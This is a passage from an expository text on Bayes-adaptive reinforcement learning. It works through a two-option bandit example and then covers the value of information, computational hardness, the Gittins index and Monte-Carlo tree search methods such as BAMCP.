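| 1 | Beta(2, 2) | 0.500 | 0.600 |
| 1 | Beta(1, 3) | 0.250 | 0.600 |
| 2 | Beta(2, 1) | 2/3 × (1 + 0.75) + 1/3 × 0.6 = 1.367 | 0.6 + 0.667 = 1.267 |
| 2 | Beta(1, 2) | 1/3 × (1 + 0.6) + 2/3 × 0.6 = 0.933 | 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.200 |
| 3 | Beta(1, 1) | 1/2 × (1 + 1.367) + 1/2 × 1.2 = 1.783 | 0.6 + 1.2 = 1.800 |

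The last entry uses 1.2 as the value of having two choices left under Beta(1, 1), because the known option is then worth 1.2 and the new one 1/2 × (1 + 0.667) + 1/2 × 0.6 = 1.133. With three choices, the best plan is therefore to take the known option every time, as the greedy agent does.

Planning is simpler in this example because once the agent prefers the known option, it never goes back to the new one. If the new option is not worth trying now, it will not be worth trying later under the same belief. Any plan that gained something from the new option with fewer choices left would gain as much now, since the agent could use the known option for the extra choices.

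With four choices the answer changes. The tree shows the hyperstates that the best plan can reach.

```
4 left, Beta(1,1): new 2.433, known 2.400 -> new
|-- reward (1/2): 3 left, Beta(2,1): new 2.067, known 1.967 -> new
|   |-- reward (2/3): 2 left, Beta(3,1): new 1.500, known 1.350 -> new
|   |   |-- reward (3/4): 1 left, Beta(4,1): new 0.800, known 0.600 -> new
|   |   |-- failure (1/4): 1 left, Beta(3,2): new 0.600, known 0.600 -> either
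|   |-- failure (1/3): 2 left, Beta(2,2): new 1.100, known 1.200 -> known
|-- failure (1/2): 3 left, Beta(1,2): new 1.533, known 1.800 -> known
```

The calculation works backward from the last choice. With two choices left, the new option is worth 3/4 × (1 + 0.8) + 1/4 × 0.6 = 1.5 after two rewards and 1/2 × (1 + 0.6) + 1/2 × 0.6 = 1.1 after a reward and a failure. With three choices left, it is worth 2/3 × (1 + 1.5) + 1/3 × 1.2 = 2.067 after a reward and 1/3 × (1 + 1.2) + 2/3 × 1.2 = 1.533 after a failure. At the start, it is worth 1/2 × (1 + 2.067) + 1/2 × 1.8 = 2.433, compared with 0.6 + 1.8 = 2.4 for the known option.

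So the Bayes-optimal agent starts exploring when it has four choices. It tries the new option, keeps choosing it as long as it gives a reward, and then switches to the known one. An agent that knew θ would expect a reward of 0.68 per choice, or 2.72 over four. Even the best plan therefore has a Bayesian regret of 2.72 − 2.433, or about 0.29, compared with 0.32 for the greedy agent.

Moradi Kalarde, Toroghi and colleagues (2026), in *Bayes-Adaptive MDPs for Rollout Allocation to Enhance GRPO Training*, solve a problem of this kind exactly. In GRPO, a method for training language models, the model answers each question several times and learns from the differences between the answers' scores. If the answers to a question are all right or all wrong, the model learns nothing from that question. The agent must divide a fixed number of answers among a batch of questions. It gives each question's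 unknown success rate a Beta(1, 1) prior and decides, one answer at a time, which question to try next. In the main version, the only reward comes at the end and depends on how much the scores vary on the question where they vary least. The researchers solve the BAMDP once, by working backwards, and store the result as a table that maps each set of counts of right and wrong answers to the next question to try. With the same number of answers as ordinary GRPO, their method raised test accuracy in all 14 combinations of model and dataset, by 0.15 to 11 percentage points.

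### The value of information

In the four-choice problem, the value of trying the new option has three parts. The first is the expected immediate reward of 0.5. The second is the 1.8 that the remaining three choices would be worth if the agent learned nothing. The third is the value of information, 0.133, which is the increase in expected reward from later choices due to seeing the result.

With probability 1/2 the trial yields a reward, which raises the value of the remaining three choices from 1.8 to 2.067, a gain of 0.267. If it fails, they are still worth 1.8. The average improvement, or value of information, is therefore 0.133. The trial gives up 0.6 − 0.5 = 0.1 in immediate reward, so the net gain is 0.033, the difference between 2.433 and 2.4. With only three choices in total, the value of information is 0.083, less than the 0.1 given up.

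Lidayan and colleagues trace the value of information to Ronald Howard's 1966 work in decision theory and define it for a BAMDP. It is the best achievable value from the present state given the agent's history, minus the best achievable value from the same state under the initial belief. For a single result, it can be negative. With five choices, an agent whose first attempt fails expects 2.4 from the other four, down from the 2.433 it would expect had it learned nothing, because it had overrated its prospects. Averaged over the possible results, the value of information is never negative, since the agent could always ignore what it saw.

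Information has value only if it can change a choice. If the agent has only one choice to make, trying the new option changes its belief as much as it would with a hundred, but the information has no value because there is no later choice to change. In an example from Lidayan and colleagues, an agent rewarded for observing things it cannot predict may indefinitely watch a television that shows random pictures, although nothing on the screen helps it earn more. An agent searching a maze, however, gains from exploring an empty section because it can then concentrate on the rest.

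Learning θ exactly before the first choice would raise the expected total from 2.4 to 2.72, so perfect information would be worth 0.32, and no amount of experimenting could be worth more. Ghavamzadeh and colleagues describe a method that approximates the value of perfect information for each action and adds it to the action's expected reward.

### Horizon and discounting

Information is more valuable when more choices remain, because the agent can use it more often. The table compares the two ways of starting for different horizons. The last column shows the Bayesian regret of the better one.

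| Number of choices | New option first | Known option throughout | Knowing θ | Regret of the best plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.600 | 0.68 | 0.080 |
| 2 | 1.133 | 1.200 | 1.36 | 0.160 |
| 3 | 1.783 | 1.800 | 2.04 | 0.240 |
| 4 | 2.433 | 2.400 | 2.72 | 0.287 |
| 5 | 3.087 | 3.000 | 3.40 | 0.313 |
| 6 | 3.741 | 3.600 | 4.08 | 0.339 |
| 10 | 6.369 | 6.000 | 6.80 | 0.431 |

For horizons of up to three choices, regret grows by 0.08 with each extra choice. With four or more choices, the agent explores and regret grows more slowly. A longer horizon also makes the agent more persistent. After one reward and one failure from the new option, an agent that began with four choices returns to the known option, while an agent that began with ten tries the new one again.

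Discounting works in the opposite direction, because exploration costs something now and pays off later. In the four-choice problem, the first trial costs 0.1. The expected gain is 0.033 on the second choice, and 0.05 on each of the third and fourth. With a discount factor γ, the net gain is

$$-0.1 + 0.033\gamma + 0.05\gamma^2 + 0.05\gamma^3,$$

which is positive only if γ is above about 0.87. At 0.9 the agent explores, and at 0.85 it does not. The caterpillar changes its mind in the same way. If γ is 0.8, going to the bush is worth 100.5 and staying on the weed is worth 105, so the Bayes-optimal caterpillar never finds out what is on the bush.

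### Stopping before the best option is clear

The agent with ten choices gives up on the new option for good if the first try fails. Its belief is then Beta(1, 2), which leaves a 16% chance that θ exceeds 0.6. If θ is in fact 0.9, one agent in ten will fail on the first try and then earn an average of 0.3 less on each of the nine remaining choices than the new option would have given. Giving up is still the best decision given the agent's prior and horizon, because with nine choices left, another try would lower its expected total reward.

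Kolter and Ng emphasise that a Bayes-optimal agent may never find the optimal policy of the true model. They contrast it with PAC-MDP algorithms, which with high probability come close to that policy on all but a limited number of steps, whichever model is true. To guarantee this, the algorithms must keep exploring until their estimates are accurate, which Kolter and Ng say takes a very large amount of exploration in practice. Their counterexample for agents that explore less is very similar to the problem above. One option has a known payoff, and the other has a random payoff with a slightly higher mean. An unlucky run of results can make such an agent choose the known option forever.

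Exploration can also end because nothing remains to learn. Arumugam and Singh consider an agent with a finite list of candidate models, one of which is true. Once the observations have identified the true model, the belief stops changing, and the Bayes-optimal policy is the optimal policy for that model.

### The sense in which the plan is optimal

A Bayes-optimal policy has the highest expected total reward over the chosen horizon when the true model is a random draw from the prior. No other policy does better on that average, including policies that use the whole history or choose at random. It can still do worse than other policies in particular environments. If the true rate is θ, the Bayes-optimal plan for four choices earns an average of

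$$1.8 + 0.4\theta + 0.4\theta^2 + 0.4\theta^3 + \theta^4.$$

| True θ | Optimal policy for that θ | Bayes-optimal plan | Known option throughout |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.40 | 1.80 | 2.40 |
| 0.3 | 2.40 | 1.97 | 2.40 |
| 0.6 | 2.40 | 2.40 | 2.40 |
| 0.9 | 3.60 | 3.43 | 2.40 |
| 1 | 4.00 | 4.00 | 2.40 |
| Average over the prior | 2.72 | 2.43 | 2.40 |

The greedy agent earns more than the Bayes-optimal one whenever θ is below 0.6, which happens 60% of the time. The Bayes-optimal agent still earns more on average, because it gains more in the other cases than it loses in these.

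The second column shows a different kind of optimum, the optimal policy of the true model. This is the best policy for somebody who already knows that model, so it never has to give up reward to gain information. Hoppmann and Scholz (2026), in *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, illustrate the difference with a racing game in which the driver does not know how slippery the track is. A Bayes-optimal driver brakes a few times early on to find out, which makes the first race slower, while a driver who already knew the track would not need to test it.

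*Minimax-Bayes Reinforcement Learning* (Kleine Buening, Dimitrakakis and colleagues, 2023) uses this distinction to split a policy's Bayesian regret into the regret of the Bayes-optimal policy, which comes from not knowing the model, and the additional regret from falling short of that policy. Of the greedy agent's regret of 0.32 with four choices, 0.287 was unavoidable for any agent with this prior, and better planning would have avoided the other 0.033. *Information-Theoretic Minimax Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning based on Duality* (2024) calls the unavoidable part the minimum Bayesian regret.

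The meaning of "optimal" also depends on what the prior represents, and Kleine Buening and colleagues distinguish two readings. If some real process draws the models, as when a clinic tests a long series of new drugs whose success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the optimal policy actually earns the most on average. If the prior is only the agent's opinion, the policy is best according to that opinion, and it can perform badly if the prior is poor.

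The plan with the highest average reward need not have the lowest worst-case regret. The Bayes-optimal plan for four choices has its largest regret, 0.6, when θ is 0, because it wastes its first choice. If an agent instead follows this plan with probability 3/4 and otherwise takes the known option throughout, its largest regret, still at θ = 0, falls to 0.45, while its average reward falls from 2.433 to 2.425. Randomising lowers the worst-case regret here, but it cannot raise the average reward under a fixed prior, because some policy that never randomises is always Bayes-optimal.

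Kleine Buening and colleagues show that, for a finite set of models, the smallest worst-case regret any policy can guarantee equals the minimum Bayesian regret under the least favourable prior, which is the prior that makes this minimum as large as possible. In their experiments, that prior differed between settings, and policies designed for it were more robust than policies that assumed a uniform prior.

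## Why the best plan can rarely be computed

The four-choice problem has so few hyperstates that a person can solve it by hand. The same backward calculation gives the Bayes-optimal policy for any problem with a fixed number of steps, if a computer can process all the hyperstates. The number of hyperstates depends partly on the number of steps, but much more on how many things the agent does not know.

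### Counting the hyperstates

If both options in the two-option problem are new and the agent has a Beta prior on each success rate, its belief consists of four counts, the successes and failures of each option. There are $\binom{n+d}{d}$ ways to fill in $d$ counts that add up to at most $n$, so 100 choices give $\binom{104}{4}$ = 4,598,126 possible beliefs. A laptop can work backwards through these in seconds.

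The calculation takes so little computation because the order of the results does not matter. With two options and two possible results, 100 choices allow 4¹⁰⁰ histories, or about 10⁶⁰, but many histories lead to the same counts. The exponential growth that Duff described is in the number of histories. If the number of counts stays fixed, the number of possible count vectors grows only as a power of the horizon.

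| Problem | Counts | Steps | Count vectors (at most) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two new options | 4 | 100 | 4.6 million |
| Two new options | 4 | 200 | 70 million |
| Five new options | 10 | 100 | 47 trillion |
| Machine, only the success rate of servicing unknown | 2 | 300 | 45,451 |
| Machine, all transition probabilities unknown | 8 | 300 | 1.8 quadrillion |

Doubling the horizon multiplies the work for two options by about 15. Adding three more options multiplies it by ten million.

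An environment with six states and two actions has 6 × 2 × 6 = 72 transition counts. After ten observations, up to 1.9 trillion count vectors are possible. This is an upper bound because each transition must start in the state where the previous one ended. Counting histories gives a tighter bound. From a known starting state, each step has two possible actions and six possible next states, so ten steps allow at most 12¹⁰, or about 62 billion, histories. Ten observations are also far too few to learn twelve probability distributions, so a useful plan would have to look much further ahead.

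### An unknown model as a hidden state

In a partially observable MDP, or POMDP, the agent cannot see the state directly. It receives observations that depend on the state and keeps a belief about which state it is in. *An Analytic Solution to Discrete Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (Poupart, Vlassis and colleagues, 2006) describes an unknown environment as a POMDP whose state is a pair, the ordinary state $s$ and the true model $M$. The agent sees $s$ exactly but never sees $M$, which stays the same. Its belief about the hidden part is a belief over models, so any method for solving POMDPs also works for a BAMDP.

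*MOMDPs* (Chadès, Carwardine and colleagues, 2012) studies the case with a finite list of candidate models, which it calls a hidden-model MDP. Its example is the Gouldian finch, a threatened bird in northern Australia. The state is whether the local population has a low or a high chance of persisting. Each year the managers can do nothing, improve the management of fire and grazing, control feral cats or provide nesting boxes. The reward is 20 for a year in the high state and 0 for a year in the low state, and any intervention subtracts 5. Four experts each estimated how the population would respond to the four actions. Their estimates became the four candidate models, which have equal prior probabilities.

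This problem has two visible states, four actions and four models, yet a standard exact solver ran out of memory when it tried to plan more than five years ahead. Part of the reason is that the solver finds the best plan for every possible weighting of the experts. A five-year plan that starts from equal weights must cover only 8⁵ = 32,768 histories, since each year has four actions and two results, but a twenty-year plan must cover 8²⁰, or about 10¹⁸.

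Chadès and colleagues used approximate solvers for longer horizons and simulated the resulting strategy. In simulations where the third expert was right that nesting boxes work best, the strategy at first favoured the second expert, because both predicted that controlling cats would help. It settled on the third after several years. When fire and grazing were the main threats, the strategy did not easily distinguish the first expert from the fourth, but it still chose the best action because both experts recommended it.

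### What PSPACE-complete means

Chadès and colleagues also prove that hidden-model MDPs are hard in general. Given a list of models, a prior, a number of steps and a target, deciding whether any policy has an expected total reward above the target is PSPACE-complete.

Computer scientists group problems by the resources needed to solve them. P contains the problems that a program can solve in time polynomial in the length of the input. PSPACE contains those that a program can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Lusena, Goldsmith and Mundhenk (2011), in *Nonapproximability Results for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, explain that PSPACE contains all of P and all of NP, the class of problems whose solutions are quick to check. A PSPACE-complete problem is in PSPACE, and every other problem in PSPACE translates into it in polynomial time. A fast method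 for one PSPACE-complete problem would therefore give a fast method for every problem in PSPACE.

Planning with a list of models is in PSPACE because a program can search the tree of histories one branch at a time, reusing the same memory for each. But the number of branches grows exponentially with the number of steps.

To show that the problem is also as hard as any in PSPACE, Chadès and colleagues start from a problem called state disambiguation, which other researchers had already shown to be PSPACE-hard. It resembles the task of a doctor who has a list of possible diseases and may order at most N tests. Each test gives a random answer from among those consistent with the true disease, and the doctor earns a reward for naming that disease at the end. Chadès and colleagues turn each disease into a model, each test into an action, and each answer into a state. The doctor can update the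 probabilities after a test with a few multiplications, but choosing the tests is hard because the best choice at each step depends on the earlier results.

Planning is somewhat easier if every model is deterministic. Bovy, Probine and colleagues (2026) note in *On the Complexity Gap Between POMDPs and Multi-Environment POMDPs* that choosing at random among deterministic POMDPs gives another deterministic POMDP, and that the planning problem is then in NP. For a list of models, this is because a fixed plan produces exactly one history under each model. With five models, the plan needs to specify actions for at most five histories, so it is short enough to write down and check.

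All these statements concern the hardest inputs. Lusena and colleagues stress that existing methods may be both fast and close to optimal on many POMDPs. But nobody can guarantee that a fast method will always come close to optimal.

### Which hardness results apply to unknown models

A special case of a hard problem can be easier than the general problem, so results about POMDPs do not automatically hold for BAMDPs. *Bayes-CPACE* (Lee, Choudhury and colleagues, 2018) cites two POMDP results to show that planning over beliefs is hard: planning is PSPACE-complete with a finite horizon and undecidable with an infinite one. "Undecidable" means that no program can answer the question correctly for every input, even with unlimited time. The proof by Chadès and colleagues shows that the PSPACE-completeness result also holds for BAMDPs with a finite list of models, but the undecidability result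 does not carry over as directly.

When rewards are discounted, undecidability rules out computing the best value exactly, but not approximating it. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the discount factor is 0.95, the rewards after step 200 add at most 0.95²⁰⁰ / 0.05, or about 0.0007, to the total. A program can therefore ignore those steps and still come within about 0.0007 of the best value in any such POMDP, although the calculation may take too long to finish in practice.

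Without discounting, planning with a finite list of possible models can be easier than planning in a general POMDP. *Multi-Environment MDPs with Prior and Universal Semantics* (Bordais and Raskin, 2026) considers an agent that has a prior over such a list and tries to reach a goal, or meet some other long-run condition, with no time limit. Even approximating the best probability of success is undecidable in a general POMDP, but the paper gives an algorithm that computes it to any precision for a finite list of models.

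Their algorithm works because the true model never changes. Suppose a deck has two kinds of card, and one kind is twice as common as the other. The player may draw a card and put it back as many times as they like before guessing which kind is more common. The two models are the two possible answers, and each draw doubles or halves the odds between them. After 30 draws, the more common kind has come up ten more times than the other on average, and a lead of ten makes the odds about 1,000 to 1. The algorithm can then drop the less probable model, which changes the probability of success by at most about 0.001. With more models, it drops one after another until a single ordinary MDP remains. In a general POMDP, the hidden state can keep changing, so the agent may become uncertain again.

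The algorithm can still take a very long time. Bordais and Raskin show that finding the value to a requested precision is NP-hard even with two models. It is easier to decide whether the agent can make its probability of success as close to 1 as it likes. This problem is undecidable for POMDPs, but Chatterjee, Doyen and colleagues (2025) show in *The Value Problem for Multiple-Environment MDPs with Parity Objective* that for a list of models it is PSPACE-complete, and that it can be solved in polynomial time if the number of models is fixed. They use no prior and ask for a strategy that succeeds under every model. Bordais and Raskin prove that the answer is the same with any prior that gives every model positive probability.

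Lusena and colleagues prove that, for general POMDPs with a finite horizon, no polynomial-time method can guarantee any fixed fraction of the best expected reward unless P equals PSPACE. A simple method does give such a guarantee when the list of models is short and no rewards are negative. It computes the optimal policy for each model, multiplies that policy's value in the model by the model's prior probability, and follows the policy with the largest product. The Bayes-optimal value cannot exceed the sum of these products, so with n models the method's expected reward is at least 1/n of that value. The proof by Chadès and colleagues concerns the exact optimum, so it does not settle how hard it is to get close to that optimum with a long list.

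### The exact solution as a set of polynomials

With a Dirichlet prior there are infinitely many possible models. Poupart and colleagues found the form that the exact solution takes in this case. The idea is easiest to see with one unknown, θ, and two choices left between the new option and the known one. Three plans matter, and each earns an average total that depends on θ:

- take the known option twice: 1.2
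- take the new option, then keep it after a reward and switch after a failure: 0.6 + 0.4θ + θ²
- take the new option twice: 2θ

To value a plan under a belief, the agent replaces θ and θ² with their averages. Under Beta(2, 1), these are 2/3 and 1/2, so the three plans are worth 1.2, 1.367 and 1.333, and the second is best. If the agent is certain that θ is 0.8, the plans are worth 1.2, 1.56 and 1.6, and the third is best. The value function gives the highest of the three plan values for each belief. If you plot each plan's value as a surface above the space of beliefs, the value function follows the highest surface at every point.

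Poupart and colleagues prove that this holds in general, with one variable for each unknown transition probability. With no steps left, the value is 0, a trivial polynomial. Each step backwards multiplies the polynomial for every possible next state by the probability of reaching that state, then adds the results and the reward. Multiplying and adding polynomials gives another polynomial, so the value is still a polynomial after every step.

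The polynomials get longer because each backward step can multiply the number of terms by the number of states. In the six-state environment, a single polynomial can have 6¹⁰, or about 60 million, terms after ten steps, although some may combine. The number of polynomials in the set can also grow. To keep the calculation manageable, Poupart and colleagues replace each polynomial with a shorter approximation after every step.

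With a finite list of models, each plan needs only one value per model instead of a polynomial. For the finches, that is four numbers, one for each expert. The number of plans still grows quickly, and at a horizon of five years the exact solver already kept 3,753 of them.

### One observation can be hard to interpret

These calculations assume that the agent knows how probable each observation is under each model. Liu (2026), in *On the Complexity of Bayesian Signal Processing*, considers a decision-maker who knows only the process that generates the observation. For example, a drug regulator may understand how a drug's safety, the design of a trial and the laboratory's procedures lead to a test result, without knowing how probable each result is.

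In Liu's model, a computer program takes the true state and a string of random bits, and outputs a signal. The decision-maker knows the program, sees one signal and chooses one action. The possible states, actions and payoffs are few and fixed. There is no later step to plan for, so the only difficulty is working out what the signal implies about the state. The probability of a signal in a given state is the share of random strings that produce it, but 100 random bits allow 2¹⁰⁰ strings, too many to check one by one.

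Liu proves that, under the standard assumption that P differs from the class PP, no polynomial-time method always finds the best action unless a single action is best in every state. This holds even if the program can produce only two signals. The proof starts with a logical formula and asks whether more than half of all possible inputs satisfy it, which is one of the hardest problems in PP. It then builds a program whose signal moves the posterior to one side of the boundary between two actions if the answer is yes, and to the other side if it is no. A method that always chose the best action would therefore also answer the question about the formula.

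Accepting a slightly worse action does not make the problem tractable if the guarantee must hold after every signal. Suppose a doctor must decide whether to treat a patient who may be sick or healthy, where the right choice is worth 1 and the wrong one 0.5. Always treating guarantees half of the best possible payoff. By Liu's result, guaranteeing even 51% of it after every signal is intractable unless P equals NP.

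Sampling works if the number of possible signals is small and the decision-maker accepts a small risk of failure. It can run the program many times for each state and count how often each signal appears. An agent with a Dirichlet belief avoids the problem because its counts give the probabilities directly. Liu's result matters more for agents whose candidate models are complicated simulators.

### Independent options and the Gittins index

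Some problems with a great many hyperstates are still easy to solve. Arumugam and Singh credit Duff and Barto with identifying bandit problems as the setting in which the Bayes-optimal policy is tractable. In 1979, the statistician John Gittins published the method for computing this policy. The method applies if the agent's beliefs about the options are independent, if the agent learns only about the option it takes, and if it discounts future rewards at a constant rate over an endless series of choices.

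Gittins's method gives each option a number, now called the Gittins index, which depends only on the agent's belief about that option. Suppose the agent can either take a sure payment at every choice or try the option, with the right to switch permanently to the sure payment later. The index is the payment at which the agent has no preference between the two. In symbols,

$$G(b) = \max_{\tau}\; \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[\sum_{t<\tau} \gamma^t r_t\big]}{\mathbb{E}\big[\sum_{t<\tau} \gamma^t\big]},$$

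where $b$ is the belief about the option, $r_t$ is the reward from try $t$, and $\tau$ is a rule for when to stop, which always allows at least one try. The best policy is to take the option with the highest index at every choice.

With a discount factor of 0.9, an option with belief Beta(1, 1) has an index of about 0.70. This is higher than its average reward of 0.5 because the index includes the value of learning about the option. The known option's index is 0.6, so the agent tries the new one. If the first try fails, the belief becomes Beta(1, 2), the index drops to about 0.50, and the agent switches permanently to the known option.

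Richard Weber's 1992 proof shows why comparing one number per option is enough. In the proof, a casino charges the agent a fee each time it takes an option. The fee for each option starts at that option's index, which is the highest fee the agent could pay without expecting a loss. If bad results push the index below the fee, the casino lowers the fee to match, and it never raises a fee. The agent then can't expect a profit under any policy, so its expected rewards are at most its expected fees.

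Each option's fee can only fall as the agent uses that option, and it does not depend on the other options. Since later payments count for less, an agent that always takes the option with the highest fee pays the most in total. The policy of choosing the highest index does this, and it breaks even because the agent never leaves an option whose index is still above its fee. Its expected rewards therefore equal the largest total fees that any policy could pay, and no other policy can earn more.

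With ten options and up to 100 choices, there are about 3 × 10²² count vectors. If all the options have the same prior, the index method needs only one table of 5,151 entries, one for each possible pair of success and failure counts.

Few other problems meet the conditions. If the number of choices is fixed, an option's value depends on how many choices remain, and taking the option with the highest index is not always optimal. In the grid that Guez and colleagues used, a reward in one cell changes the belief about other cells. The machine problem also fails the conditions because servicing the machine today changes what running it will earn tomorrow, so the operator cannot value the two actions separately.

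### Problems whose uncertainty soon runs out

Planning over beliefs is necessary only while the agent is still learning. Arumugam and Singh use this to measure how hard it is to solve a BAMDP with $m$ possible models. The information horizon of a policy is the first step by which the agent knows which model is true in every possible history. The information horizon of the problem, $I$, is the largest information horizon of any policy.

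Suppose that, after rounding beliefs to a fine grid, there are $X$ hyperstates. Working backwards through all T steps then takes a number of operations proportional to

$$X \cdot A \cdot S \cdot m \cdot T.$$

A program can instead solve the $m$ ordinary MDPs first, use their values as the values at step $I$, and work backwards over hyperstates only from there. The cost becomes proportional to

$$m \cdot S \cdot A \cdot \big(X \cdot I + S \cdot (T - I)\big).$$

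With 10 states, 4 actions, 5 models, 100,000 hyperstates and 1,000 steps, the first formula gives 20 billion operations. If the information horizon is 10, the second gives about 200 million.

A problem has a finite information horizon only if every policy leads to certainty, and few problems meet this condition. One that does is a robot that could be in any of five buildings and recognises which one from the first room it enters. The operator who thinks that servicing works with probability either 0.35 or 0.7 can never be certain, because no series of successes and failures rules out either rate. The horizon would be infinite anyway, because one possible policy is never to service the machine. Arumugam and Singh acknowledge that counting every policy may be too strict, and suggest considering a smaller set.

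They also propose shortening the information horizon by epistemic state abstraction, in which the planner replaces the continuous range of beliefs with a finite set. Every belief must be within a distance δ of some member of the set, and the set must include complete certainty in each model. With two models and δ = 0.05, the eleven probabilities 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1 are enough. If the operator starts with equal beliefs and sees four failed services in a row, the probability of the lower rate rises to 0.957. The planner rounds this to 1 and stops considering the other rate, although that rate still has a 4% chance of being the true one.

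Arumugam and Singh show that if rewards lie between 0 and 1, a policy based on the rounded beliefs loses at most 4δ(T − 1)T² compared with the Bayes-optimal policy. For ten steps, this is 3,600δ, so guaranteeing a loss of at most 1, out of a possible total reward of 10, requires δ to be about 0.0003. That takes a set of about 1,800 beliefs with two models and more than two trillion with five. However, the bound covers the worst case, and a coarser set may do well in practice.

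Lee and colleagues also use a finite set of representative beliefs for robots whose states and actions are continuous. The set needs to cover only the beliefs the robot can reach from its prior, which may be a small part of all possible beliefs.

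## Approximating the best plan

A complete plan covers every belief the agent might hold, but the agent will pass through only one sequence of them. It can save work by searching ahead from its current hyperstate before each decision. It can also solve an ordinary MDP that includes a bonus for actions it has rarely tried. Alternatively, its designer can train a policy in advance on thousands of models drawn from the prior, so that the agent does no planning when it acts.

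### Searching ahead before each decision

Sparse sampling, which Kearns, Mansour and Ng published in 1999, replaces the sum over all next states in the Bellman equation with an average over a few random draws. For each action, the program draws, say, five next states, repeats this from each of them down to a fixed depth, and then computes values from the deepest level back up. The amount of computation no longer depends on the number of states, but it grows quickly with depth. With two actions and five draws per action, each extra step multiplies the number of branches by ten, so a search six steps deep ends in a million branches.

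Later versions put hyperstates in the tree and expand only the promising parts. Guez and colleagues describe one that picks actions by drawing a model from the belief at each decision point. Another, BFS3, keeps upper and lower bounds on each value and uses them to decide where to search next. Both must update the belief throughout the tree. These updates take little computation with Dirichlet counts, but in the infinite grid each one needs its own long series of samples.

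Guez and colleagues designed Bayes-adaptive Monte-Carlo planning, or BAMCP, to avoid those updates. It builds the tree from many simulations, each of which goes as follows:

1. Draw one model from the agent's current posterior, and use it for the whole simulation.
2. Starting from the current hyperstate, choose an action by the rule below, draw the next state from the model, and move to the hyperstate for that longer history. Repeat as long as the hyperstate is already in the tree.
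3. On reaching a hyperstate that is not in the tree, add it. Then play on in the same model with a simple policy, the rollout policy, until later rewards are too heavily discounted to matter.
4. For every action taken inside the tree, update the running average of the rewards that followed it.

The rule in step 2 chooses the action with the highest value of

$$Q(h,a) + c\,\sqrt{\frac{\log N(h)}{N(h,a)}},$$

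where $Q(h,a)$ is the average reward that followed action $a$ after history $h$, $N(h)$ is the number of simulations that passed through $h$, $N(h,a)$ is the number that took $a$ there, and $c$ is a setting. Suppose that 100 simulations of the four-choice problem have gone by. Ninety started with the known option and averaged 2.4, and ten started with the new one and averaged 2.1. With $c$ = 3, the known option scores 3.08 and the new one 4.14, so the next simulation starts with the new one. This exploration costs only computing time, since it happens in the agent's simulations.

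When time runs out, the agent acts in the real environment, taking the action with the highest average. It then updates its belief based on the result and searches again from the new hyperstate.

### Why one model per simulation is enough

A simulation can use one model throughout, even though the agent's belief should change as results come in. In the two-option problem, suppose that 10,000 simulations start by taking the new option, each with its own θ drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. About 5,000 of them receive a reward. High values of θ produce rewards more often, so the average θ among those 5,000 is about 2/3, the mean of Beta(2, 1), which is the belief the agent would hold after a real reward. If these simulations take the new option again, about two thirds of them receive a second reward, as the Bellman equation for hyperstates requires. The program doesn't need to apply Bayes' rule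 inside the tree, because the simulations with low values of θ mostly go down the no-reward branch.

Guez and colleagues prove by induction that a history of any length comes up in the simulations with the same probability as in the BAMDP. The search is therefore equivalent to running UCT, a standard tree-search method, on the BAMDP itself, so an earlier proof that UCT converges also applies. As the number of simulations grows, the estimated value approaches the Bayes-optimal value, to within a small error that comes from ignoring distant rewards.

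The proof requires that action choices inside the tree do not depend on the drawn model. If the simulated agent could see θ, it would take the new option only when θ exceeds 0.6. The average would then approach 2.72, the value for an agent that already knows θ, instead of the 2.433 that the real agent can achieve.

Convergence can be slow when two actions are close in value. In the four-choice problem, the two ways of starting differ in value by only 0.033, while the total reward of a simulation has a standard deviation of about 1. Even if every simulation played the remaining choices perfectly, 100 simulations of each start would put the better one ahead only about 59% of the time. Making the difference twice its standard error takes about 7,700 simulations of each. Guez and colleagues saw the same effect when they compared BAMCP with the Gittins index on bandit problems. In one of their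 slowest cases, the two options were worth 10.088 and 10.084, so choosing the wrong one loses little reward.

### Lazy sampling, rollouts and results

BAMCP uses lazy sampling, drawing the transition probabilities for a state and action only when a simulation reaches them. This saves computation because a short simulation visits few states. If the probabilities depend on shared unknowns, BAMCP draws those first. Lazy sampling made the search 35 times faster in a maze with 264 states. It is essential in the infinite grid, where a complete model would contain infinitely many row and column qualities.

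The rollout policy matters most when there are few simulations. Guez and colleagues use Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action without a model, to learn this policy from the agent's real experience, and they make half of its choices random. Rollouts then tend to reach places where the agent has already found rewards.

They tested BAMCP in 2012 against three other methods under limits on planning time. The table gives the total reward in each problem.

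| | Double loop, 9 states | 5 × 5 grid | 10 × 10 grid | Maze, 264 states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steps taken | 1,000 | 1,000 | 2,000 | 20,000 |
| Planning time per step | 0.25 s | 1 s | 1 s | 1.5 s |
| BAMCP | 387.6 | 72.9 | 32.7 | 965.2 |
| BFS3 | 382.2 | 66.0 | 10.4 | 240.9 |
| SBOSS | 371.5 | 59.3 | 21.8 | 671.3 |
| BEB | 386.0 | 67.5 | 10.0 | 184.6 |

SBOSS draws several models and merges them into one optimistic model. BEB plans with the mean model and a bonus. The gaps between the algorithms are small on the small problems and large on the others. Guez and colleagues tuned the rivals separately for each problem but left BAMCP's constant $c$ unchanged, which gave the rivals an advantage. Extra planning time helped BAMCP and, with suitable settings, BFS3, but it didn't help BEB. SBOSS got worse with more samples because its merged model became too optimistic.

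The maze shows why BAMCP uses averages of simulated rewards. The agent can get no reward there for many steps, so BFS3's upper bounds stay too high until its tree reaches the depth of a solution, even if one simulation solves the maze. In BAMCP, a single successful simulation immediately raises the averages along its path.

If no simulation reaches a reward, however, every average is zero and the agent's choice is arbitrary. *Efficient Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Temporal Logic Specifications* reports such a case on a slippery ten-by-ten grid, where the agent has to visit three places in order. After 75 training episodes, standard BAMCP succeeded in 7.8% of tests. A version whose tree also recorded the agent's progress through the task, and which gave a small reward for each completed stage, succeeded in 99.8%. Without the stage rewards, that version succeeded in only 5.7%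 after 75 episodes and took 175 episodes to learn the task.

Search typically fails because it runs too few simulations. If the agent repeats the search from the same hyperstate with fresh random draws and gets a different action each time, either the actions are nearly equal in value or the search is too short. Running it for twice as long usually shows which. Guez and colleagues warn that UCT can be misled for a long time when the best policy lies in a part of the tree where rewards are generally low. Repeated searches may then agree on the same wrong action, so this check would miss the problem.

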